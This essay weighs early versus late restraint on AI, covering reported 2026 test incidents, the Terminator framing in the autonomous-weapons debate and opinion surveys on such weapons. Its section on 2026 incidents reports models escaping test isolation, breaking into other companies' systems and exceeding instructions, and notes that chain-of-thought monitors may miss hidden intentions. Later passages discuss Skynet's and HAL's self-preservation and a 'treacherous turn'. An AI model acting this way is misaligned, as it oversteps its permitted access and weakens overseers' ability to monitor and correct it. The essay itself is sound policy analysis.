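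They argued there that restrictions on what companies may release would gain a few months at most, because competitors and open models soon catch up. They also recalled earlier overreactions, such as the first draft of a Senate bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. Another was the US government's restrictions on exporting encryption software, which later made online banking and shopping possible. But they conceded that American governments have done little of the work that resilience requires. Resilience therefore has the same weakness as an early ban, because both depend on governments acting before the harm is obvious.

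### The incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI's risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Most proposals for early restraint make a similar assumption by treating deployment as the deadline. Events in 2026 made that deadline look too late for the most capable models.

OpenAI disclosed that, during its cybersecurity tests, models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody told them to target Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests.

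In August, OpenAI announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 25 September, it disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that a second pause followed within hours of the disclosure. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again in future. Training resumed on 1 October.

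People discovered these failures, the company stopped the training, and engineers changed the controls, so the failures were not final in Bostrom's sense. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers will learn from mistakes. But where the mistakes happened is much less reassuring, since the models attacked another company's systems while still being tested.

A defender of Bostrom's argument can reply that these models were too weak to prevent correction, and that success with them is little evidence that stronger ones can be corrected. Another, more practical concern is that OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning is not always an accurate account of what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said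 the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

Yudkowsky's prediction about alarms was fairly accurate. The incidents were serious enough to make a leading company stop work twice, but people did not generally agree on what they meant. A headline on the site of the analyst firm Constellation Research included the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had hacked three companies.

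### Reviews before use and before release

Restraining AI before deployment usually involves testing it, and the Hugging Face incident happened during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how dangerous their hacking skills were. Without such tests, a company would not know what it was about to release. Requiring restraint earlier therefore cannot remove the danger, but it can make the company contain a model before testing what the model can do.

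OpenAI's rules already partly allowed for this. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI went further in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

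| Stage | What can go wrong | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | The model gets out of its test environment | Isolation from the internet, with a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Use by staff | The model exceeds its instructions while working with company systems | Review beforehand, tests of its behaviour and close monitoring |
| Public release | Customers misuse the model, or its errors affect many people | A further review and protections suited to large-scale use |

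Each move gives the model access to more people and more computers, so a mistake can do more damage before anyone corrects it. The review before staff use includes models the company may never sell, which a rule about public release would not cover. Before release, reviewers can consider dangers that appear only when millions of strangers use a model. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra at this last stage. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

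Neither review would have prevented a failure during research. For that stage, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI describes this as a goal, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

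The arrangement resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which also requires approval at two stages and leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the system. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them, overseen by a board committee. Leaders who fear being overtaken have a reason to approve a model whose safety is in doubt, as Musk warned in 2017. Legal duties still apply mainly to the final stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers released models but only some risks from internal use.

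### Calls for early rules in November 2026

OpenAI itself has asked governments to act urgently. It wants them to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, which would reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule. It also makes a too-late argument for resilience, which involves no ban. It describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can help people repair their systems before attackers have the same abilities.

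Political leaders made broader appeals in November 2026. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

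In 2019, diplomats working on autonomous weapons endorsed human responsibility in principles that created no new obligations. A compact on AI could easily have the same result. To do more, it would have to specify who may stop a training run, what evidence a company must produce before continuing one, and whether an outsider can check that evidence before the company's own staff start using the model.

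## Is the Terminator a fair comparison?

*The Terminator* is the best-known story about intelligent machines escaping human control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons say their subject is nothing like the film, and many people who worry about advanced AI say the same about theirs. They are right about the film's robots, but its explanation of why the machines attack is closer to what AI safety researchers fear than many of them have admitted.

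### From *R.U.R.* to Skynet

In the robot-apocalypse scenario, machines turn on humanity and kill or subdue it. Later stories followed the pattern of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also gave English the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, governments arm some of them as soldiers, and the workers eventually rebel and wipe out the human race.

In *The Terminator* (1984), the American armed forces entrust their defences to a computer system, Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. When the survivors begin to win, Skynet sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of their leader. Most of the film follows the cyborg's pursuit of her, and Skynet is described in only a few lines of dialogue. Newspapers often illustrate stories about AI with a picture of the cyborg, a metal skeleton under living skin,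 played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

*Terminator 2* (1991) contains a short version of the too-late argument. The government removes human decisions from strategic defence on 4 August 1997. Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August, its operators try to switch it off, and it fights back. They could presumably have stopped it at any time in the 25 days after deployment, but they had no reason to.

### Who brought the films into the debate

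The press was already using the term "killer robots" four months before *The Terminator* opened, when *Newsweek* published "Birth of the Killer Robots". By 2007 journalists were using the film in reports on military robots, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Its author, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter, later published *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of the campaign against autonomous weapons. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events because scholars often claimed that popular fiction influences world politics but had rarely tested the claim.

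In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter attributed most of the science fiction to "the media and independent bloggers" rather than to campaigners. When diplomats first discussed the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline and a picture from *The Terminator*. Campaigners' own opinion articles got the same treatment, since editors usually pick the headlines and pictures. Several of these writers told Carpenter they were dismayed.

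At the Geneva meeting, no campaigner mentioned either film from the floor. Carpenter reports that the speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to dismiss the campaign's case as hype. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began with a slide from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Ronald Arkin accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype". Critics could use the film to present an argument about the laws of war as science fiction.

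Carpenter's account relies partly on what campaigners told her about their own motives, and they had an interest in blaming the press. Her bibliography lists two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". One appeared on the campaign's website and the other on that of Human Rights Watch, so newspaper editors can't have written those titles. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, who had been Human Rights Watch's Washington director, posted a satirical video based on *Terminator 2* in a personal capacity to argue for precaution. Carpenter thought such jokes helped specialists stay on friendly terms while they disagreed. The press probably supplied most of the film references, but campaigners used a few when it suited them.

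### Choosing the name "killer robots"

According to Carpenter, disarmament charities at first refused to help Noel Sharkey's committee for robot arms control because they feared people would laugh at the subject as science fiction. By 2013 they had changed their minds and put "killer robots" in the campaign's name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the choice with a lesson from the television series *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor".

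The name "killer robots" is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue through one picture or comparison. Carpenter thought the name affected how the media covered the campaign, although it made no difference to support for a ban in her survey. The campaigners tried to control the image it brought to mind. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and they used the term "fully autonomous weapons" with diplomats and military lawyers. Wareham said their first press release stated that they were not talking about the Terminator.

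Sharkey made the same denial in the *Guardian* in December 2012. In *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped* (Sharkey, 2012), he defended Human Rights Watch's new report and wrote that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet" about the machines. He called them mindless, which makes them almost the opposite of the film's Skynet, which attacks because it understands its situation. In Sharkey's example, a robot shoots a child holding an ice cream because it doesn't understand what is happening.

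The press still used the film despite such denials. In Mother Jones' *Lethal Battlefield Robots*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch says the campaign is concerned with "stealth bombers and armored vehicles—not Terminators". The picture at the top of the article, captioned "We're not quite there yet," is credited to 20th Century Fox.

### *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped organise the open letter of 2015, met the same confusion in the US Department of Defense. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described a meeting with a very senior official, who assured his visitors "with a straight face" that, according to the department's experts, such weapons would never take over the planet as Skynet does. Russell decided that if this man had no idea what worried the researchers, probably nobody else did either,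 and that a film might explain it better.

Russell wrote a one-page outline for the film *Slaughterbots*, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. Russell presented it in Geneva during the UN talks of November 2017, at an event that the campaign hosted, as Cussins reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (2017). In the film, which lasts just under eight minutes, a company's chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. The drone blows a hole in a dummy's head, and the executive says that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

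The drones in the film obey their owners rather than rebelling, and the danger comes from how many there are and who gets hold of them. Russell compared the drones to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. Once a machine can kill without supervision, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". He thought somebody attacking with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who would do the job better, and would need autonomy only to attack with tens of thousands.

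He also thought the weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, because it would be useful even if it worked only half the time. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce it in less than two years.

Coverage of Russell's film *Slaughterbots* repeated the comparison with The Terminator. The Next Web titled its review *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons makes The Terminator look like a Disney film*. According to Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I*, Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, said that "the robots are not taking over the world", though the film had not suggested that they were.

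### Scharre's criticism and the reply

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, attacked the film that December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Washington think tank where he worked, reprints the opening of his article. He thought it "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Scharre agreed that the technology existed. His objection, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, was that the story needs four further assumptions:

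- Governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he wrote that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but thought the parts were too common for any ban to prevent it.

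Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces passages in which they maintained that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". They argued that an arms race would shift power from states, which are constrained by treaties and trade, to groups that are not. They also thought the historical record contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would fail. Russell had already given Crowder the example of chemical weapons. The recipes are easy to find, and Syria had used small amounts, but the treaty had kept anyone from mass-producing them.

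Russell explained the plan in more detail to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He accepted that governments could not stop the software from spreading, so he argued that a ban should apply to the physical weapons. An armed group might convert some civilian drones, but it could not secretly run a factory that made millions of weapons. He suggested that a treaty also require a physical gap between a piloted drone's computer and its firing circuit, so that a software update could not make the drone autonomous. That would ease the inspection problem Wendell Wallach described, at least in countries that accepted the rule.

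Some of Russell's figures are guesses, such as his suggestion that the drones might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. That seems very low for something that also needs motors, a camera and a processor. Scharre's chicken wire protects people behind a window but not people in the street.

Both men expected small groups to carry out drone attacks, and neither thought a treaty could prevent all of them. They disagreed mainly about whether governments would mass-produce the weapons and then lose control of them. In February 2018, Scharre wrote that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still have "major disagreements about how that technology is likely to play out" (CNAS, 2018). In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) cited a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger attacks with more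 autonomy, but probably not on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

That prediction has held up so far. Drones that strike independently were still rare in November 2026, even by activists' account, so the mass murders in *Slaughterbots* are still a forecast. The Future of Life Institute has kept using the name. It released a sequel in 2021, and its *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) backed the Red Cross's proposal for a treaty that would include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

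Scharre disliked the Terminator comparison as much as Russell did. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he told listeners to imagine the film's humanoid robot "and then just throw that away". He preferred to compare the weapons to cars, which gain a little more autonomy each year, starting with self-parking and automatic braking and eventually having no steering wheel. This comparison fits Sharkey's prediction that the weapons would arrive piecemeal.

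### Does Skynet hate people?

Researchers who worried about advanced AI also objected when the press exaggerated their concerns. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a mild letter about research priorities. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) condemned the resulting headlines for evoking "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, complained that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle". But within days Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the magazine's writer admitted having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

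Critics usually complain that the film gives the machines the wrong motive. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objected to the many articles illustrated with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face and argued that the risks of AI come from indifference rather than malevolence. An indifferent system would harm people because they were in the way of something else it was doing, much as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without malice.

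Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, said on a podcast in March 2021 that films in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work on the subject. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible expected computers to spontaneously want to hurt people.

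skluug, a pseudonymous writer, quotes both of them in the 2022 essay "AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not" and replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the system "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, it fights back when people try to pull the plug. Both are reasons of self-preservation. This is roughly the researchers' argument that a system with almost any goal will try to avoid interference. The essay suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

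The essay is right about the dialogue, but the match is not exact. Researchers expect an AI to resist being switched off because that would prevent it from achieving some other goal, and the films never mention such a goal for Skynet. They suggest that the trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware, which the researchers' argument does not require. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example. HAL turns against the crew after they discuss shutting it down, which it believes would endanger the mission.

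Skynet also differs from the system in Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", which behaves well while it is weak. The operators in *Terminator 2* notice a change in Skynet and panic, but with Bostrom's system there might be no change to notice.

### Objections to the comparison

The easiest objection to answer is that *The Terminator* involves time travel. People who ask whether AI risk is like the film want to know whether machines might exterminate people, not whether a cyborg will come from the future, and skluug thinks they deserve a direct answer.

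Another objection is that the war in the films is too even. Skynet never does anything especially clever, such as inventing a weapon that people could not understand, probably because the war would then end too quickly for a film. For skluug, this means only that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". But the human survivors are winning by the time Skynet sends its cyborg back, so in this story people recover control decades after deployment, though with terrible loss of life. Anyone who takes the plot seriously might conclude that AI can still be restrained after it is deployed.

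Some researchers expect AI to fail in ways quite unlike *The Terminator*. In a *Vox* article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", Dylan Matthews described two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one, people gradually lose influence as they hand more decisions to systems that pursue the wrong targets. In the other, systems that have sought influence for themselves remain dangerous after a wider breakdown. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that controlling the military was a central example, and that the second scenario was more like *The Terminator*. The objection to the comparison still applies to the gradual scenario, which has no moment when the machines attack.

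The last objection is that people who make the comparison sound crazy. The essay answers that denying the likeness is dishonest and a poor tactic. If a speaker insists that the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will think either that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. Films can also help a cause. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who believes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win support for work on asteroids. But people had recently watched a real comet hit Jupiter, and Ord was not optimistic that this success could be repeated for other risks.

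In a later post, skluug took back part of the argument, saying that it had been too strong to call the denials "fundamentally dishonest". Whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of opinion, and busy people may dismiss an idea that looks silly before they hear the reasons for it. Readers had pointed out that engineers and officials were particularly likely to do this. Skluug also acknowledged having used "AI risk" to mean only the danger that AI with the wrong goals might destroy humanity, and that it made little sense to compare other risks, such as biased algorithms or mass surveillance, to Skynet.

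In the later post, skluug thought the most serious omission was the robots. People who hear "yes, like *The Terminator*" will probably picture a metal skeleton walking over human skulls, when they ought to picture researchers working on a technical problem. But skluug still defended the comparison, because an unlikely picture may be better than none. Piper had compared AI risk to the tobacco company Philip Morris on the podcast, and skluug doubted that this comparison would leave listeners with any picture. One reader found that the film made the danger feel more real to people, while others had found the opposite. Another reader sensibly suggested testing these personal impressions.

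### Which fears the films fit

The first Terminator film illustrates well the fear that a weapon will attack the wrong people. The cyborg knows only its target's name and city, so it works through the telephone directory and kills two other women called Sarah Connor. In the language of the arms debate, its target profile is too broad and it has no way to check. It also feels no pity, a lack that Human Rights Watch counted against real robots in 2012. The comparison is misleading about intelligence, because the cyborg can talk, drive and imitate voices, whereas the weapons that worry Sharkey can barely tell one kind of vehicle from another.

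The films are nearly useless for understanding the fear that the weapons will spread, because Skynet owns all the machines and no dictator or terrorist can buy one. Each Terminator is also extremely hard to destroy, while a small drone is dangerous because it is expendable. *Slaughterbots* depicts this danger much better, even if Scharre was right that the film exaggerates it.

The fear that AI will escape human control fits Skynet's story best, particularly the decision to hand over a vital system and the failed attempt to switch it off. Almost everything the films show after that is misleading, including the robot soldiers and the long war. The timing is also misleading, because Skynet becomes dangerous 25 days after it goes into service, while the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still being tested.

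## What the framing did to public opinion

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused it of frightening people into opposing autonomous weapons. Before the campaign launched in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics". In *Duck of Minerva*, Charli Carpenter replied that the accusation made sense only if the term "killer robots" made people more afraid of the weapons.

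Researchers have since tested that idea and a related one, that films such as *The Terminator* turn people against the weapons. In both cases they found little effect on average opinion. People change their answers much more readily when a question mentions the safety of their own soldiers, a rival's weapons or the risk of killing civilians by mistake.

### Testing the name

In 2013, Carpenter added questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. YouGov matched the sample to the population on age, race, income, education, politics and several other traits. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, and nearly 40% of the whole sample opposed them strongly. Another 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. In answer to a second question, 53% supported the campaign for a ban.

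Carpenter tested the effect of the name by varying the wording between halves of the sample. In the first question, 500 people read about "robotic weapons" and the other 500 about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The answers differed only slightly, within the survey's margin of error.

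With 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about six percentage points. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the name, but it could have missed a small one. It also tested the name only on people who were already answering a question about machines that choose whom to kill. A frightening name might still draw attention to the subject from people who would otherwise never think about it, and Carpenter believed it had done this in the press.

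Support for the ban campaign was about the same under either name. This also counts against the opposite worry, which a reader raised in a comment on Carpenter's post, that a comic-book name would make people take the subject less seriously.

Carpenter asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Opponents most often wrote that machines cannot judge a situation as well as people can. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or the possibility of error, and a significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Supporters most often wanted to protect American troops. Carpenter concluded that the campaign was expressing a fear people already had, but she had sorted only about half of the answers by then and described the analysis as preliminary.

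Some other findings need similar caution. Opposition was highest among serving soldiers, at 73%, compared with 63% among veterans, but a sample of 1,000 Americans contains very few serving soldiers. Carpenter also thought the survey might understate opposition, because many people who ticked "not sure" also wrote that they were worried. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." That person does sound like an opponent, but counting undecided respondents as opponents depends on a researcher's reading of their comments.

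### Testing the films

Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, published an experiment on films in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They describe it in Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones each person had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards.

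The list reminded the first group of robot films. If thinking about those films makes people more hostile to the weapons, that group should have been more opposed than the second, but Young and Carpenter found no significant difference. When they compared the two sets of words for the weapons again, allowing for other influences on people's answers, the wording still made no difference.

People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than people who had seen few, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Being reminded of the films had this effect only on the most devoted fans, who were too few to change the average for the whole sample.

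Some of these results are stronger evidence about cause and effect than others. The researchers controlled who saw the list first, so comparing the two halves tests the effect of the reminder. They did not control who had watched the films. Fans may oppose the weapons because of the films, but people who already distrust military technology may also enjoy films in which it goes wrong, or fans may read more about robots. The reminder's extra effect on devoted fans is better evidence that films can influence people, because the researchers chose who received the reminder. But that result comes from a small part of one sample, where a chance result is more likely, so it needs replication.

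A reminder also cannot show what Americans would think if nobody had made *The Terminator*. Most people in both halves of the sample probably knew the story already. If it had shaped their views years earlier, another mention might add nothing, and the experiment would find no effect. Young and Carpenter point out that few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. That is some evidence against a hidden influence, though people do not always know where their fears come from.

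The experiment also covered only one country. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers still lacked an in-depth understanding of how people in different cultures receive stories about such weapons. They surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States to help find out.

### Polls without the name

The largest early polls also suggest that opposition does not depend on the words "killer robots". Ipsos polled 18,795 people in 26 countries in 2018. According to its report, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the question used the official term and explained that the weapons would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Even so, 61% opposed their use and 22% were in favour.

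Opinion varied between countries. In India, 50% supported the weapons and 37% opposed them, while Israelis were evenly divided at 41% each. Opposition was 60% in China, 54% in Great Britain and 52% in the United States.

The campaign treated the results as a sign of growing pressure on governments. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that "public expectations are rising" (Human Rights Watch, 2019). But the 2017 poll had covered only 23 of the 26 countries, leaving out Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, so the overall figures for the two years describe slightly different groups. In December 2020 Ipsos polled 28 countries for the campaign and found 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Human Rights Watch also said that 75% of people "with a firm opinion" were opposed, which excludes those who were unsure.

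The campaign had an interest in the result, but the wording of the 2018 poll was fair. A more serious limitation is that Ipsos did not mention any situation in which an army might want the weapons. Those who said no could include both people who oppose all weapons and people who had never considered the subject and might say yes after hearing that these weapons could save soldiers' lives.

### Troops, rivals and public conscience

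Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this possibility with a survey experiment in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He asked some Americans a plain question much like Carpenter's and gave others a reason to want the weapons. Support rose when people were told that the weapons would protect American troops, or that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Among those given no reason, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, so these percentages represent the whole country less reliably than Carpenter's.

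Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context, and that it was "too early" to say the weapons violated the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch had used the clause, which appeals to public conscience, to argue for a ban. Carpenter strongly disagreed with Horowitz, and the two exchanged posts on the Duck of Minerva website in March 2016.

In Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She also complained that Horowitz had offered only reasons to like the weapons. He did not ask anyone to imagine one killing civilians, running out of control or making wars more likely, although people in her own survey had raised such fears. Above all, she thought he had measured the wrong thing. She argued that a conscience is supposed to limit what people do for their own advantage, so people who accept the weapons when offered an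 advantage may still object to them morally. She compared this with torture, which most Americans opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even though some accepted it in a hypothetical emergency.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had changed one piece of information at a time to see whether it altered people's views, which is the usual purpose of such an experiment. He denied that the design was biased, because he had told some people that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out weapons that were definitely worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed. He wanted to know how firm that opposition was, and if none of the reasons he gave people had weakened it, that would have been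 striking evidence for her side.

Horowitz also thought a question that included no arguments was less neutral than it looked. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so they may make up an opinion on the spot, and asking them to explain it may not help, because people often struggle to put moral feelings into words. In a real political debate, they would also hear governments and campaigners argue for their positions, so an experiment that includes some of those arguments may predict later opinion better than a question without any.

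In a comment under Horowitz's post, Carpenter said she did not object to survey experiments as such. But she thought he had asked people to turn their consciences off "long enough to answer your survey questions". She accepted that polls were a crude measure and that evidence from one country could not settle what the world's conscience required.

Carpenter and Horowitz agreed about most of the data. Carpenter was right that an experiment that tells people only about the weapons' advantages cannot show how much further opposition would grow if they also heard about the dangers. Horowitz was also right that a majority that shrinks after one sentence is weak support for a legal claim about humanity's conscience. It is doubtful, too, that the Martens Clause can be applied by counting survey answers. Horowitz cited Peter Asaro, a founder of the committee for robot arms control, who regards public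 attitudes as only one part of public conscience.

Later surveys have confirmed that rivalry affects public opinion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup questioned 3,128 Americans in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Opponents of developing "AI-enabled weapons" outnumbered supporters by 48% to 39%. When Gallup asked what respondents would think if another country were developing them, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. These figures are not directly comparable with Carpenter's because "AI-enabled weapons" includes many that leave the choice of target to a person.

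*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports an experiment on rivalry with 2,500 Americans. People became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so some people may have taken the news as a sign that the weapons were useful or respectable.

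The same study has a more encouraging result for supporters of a treaty. Competition from other countries did not change people's support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This matters for P4, the premise that an early rule would hold, because it suggests that rivalry can make voters less willing to give up the weapons alone without weakening their support for limits on everyone.

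### How much mistakes matter

Ronald Arkin argued in 2013 that armies might have a duty to use robots if the robots behaved better than soldiers. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, describes an experiment testing whether Americans would accept this. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through an online platform and asked them to imagine a United Nations operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a nearby village and can attack it with either of two drones. A pilot chooses the target of one, and a computer program chooses the target of the other.

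Everyone read that the drone might mistake civilians for insurgents and kill them. One group read nothing more. Others also read, supposedly based on earlier operations, that the risk of such mistakes was the same for both drones, or either somewhat or much higher for the piloted one. Each person then chose which drone the commander should use.

In the group with no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and his colleagues report most of the other results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing a drone are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who don't, so 7% means odds of about 0.075. When people learned that the risks were equal, the odds doubled to about 0.15, or 13%. When the piloted drone was somewhat riskier, they rose tenfold again. The table gives the approximate shares for these ratios.

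| What people learned about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. About a third of people still preferred a human pilot even after reading that the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. Most of the others seem to have objected to autonomous weapons because they believed these weapons make more mistakes. A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. Without any information about risk, people guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for a piloted one.

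Rosendorf and his colleagues also tested two objections that better software could not easily remove. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This assurance made no significant difference, although in another survey most people thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone.

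The other objection was that death by algorithm violates human dignity. A month later, 836 of the original participants answered questions about dignity, and those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. This counts against Rosert and Sauer's advice that campaigners should argue mainly from dignity, because many people have a moral objection but don't seem to describe it in terms of dignity.

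Rosendorf and his colleagues concluded that the public would support autonomous weapons if they proved more reliable than people, and that a ban might then be hard to sustain. Their experiment probably exaggerates how easily this would happen, because participants received a simple, undisputed comparison. No such comparison exists for real combat, where armies would publish favourable figures, campaigners would challenge them and most people would not know whom to believe. The result still gives campaigners a reason to hurry, because a ban based on fear of mistakes will be easier to win before the weapons become accurate, though it would be harder to keep once they do.

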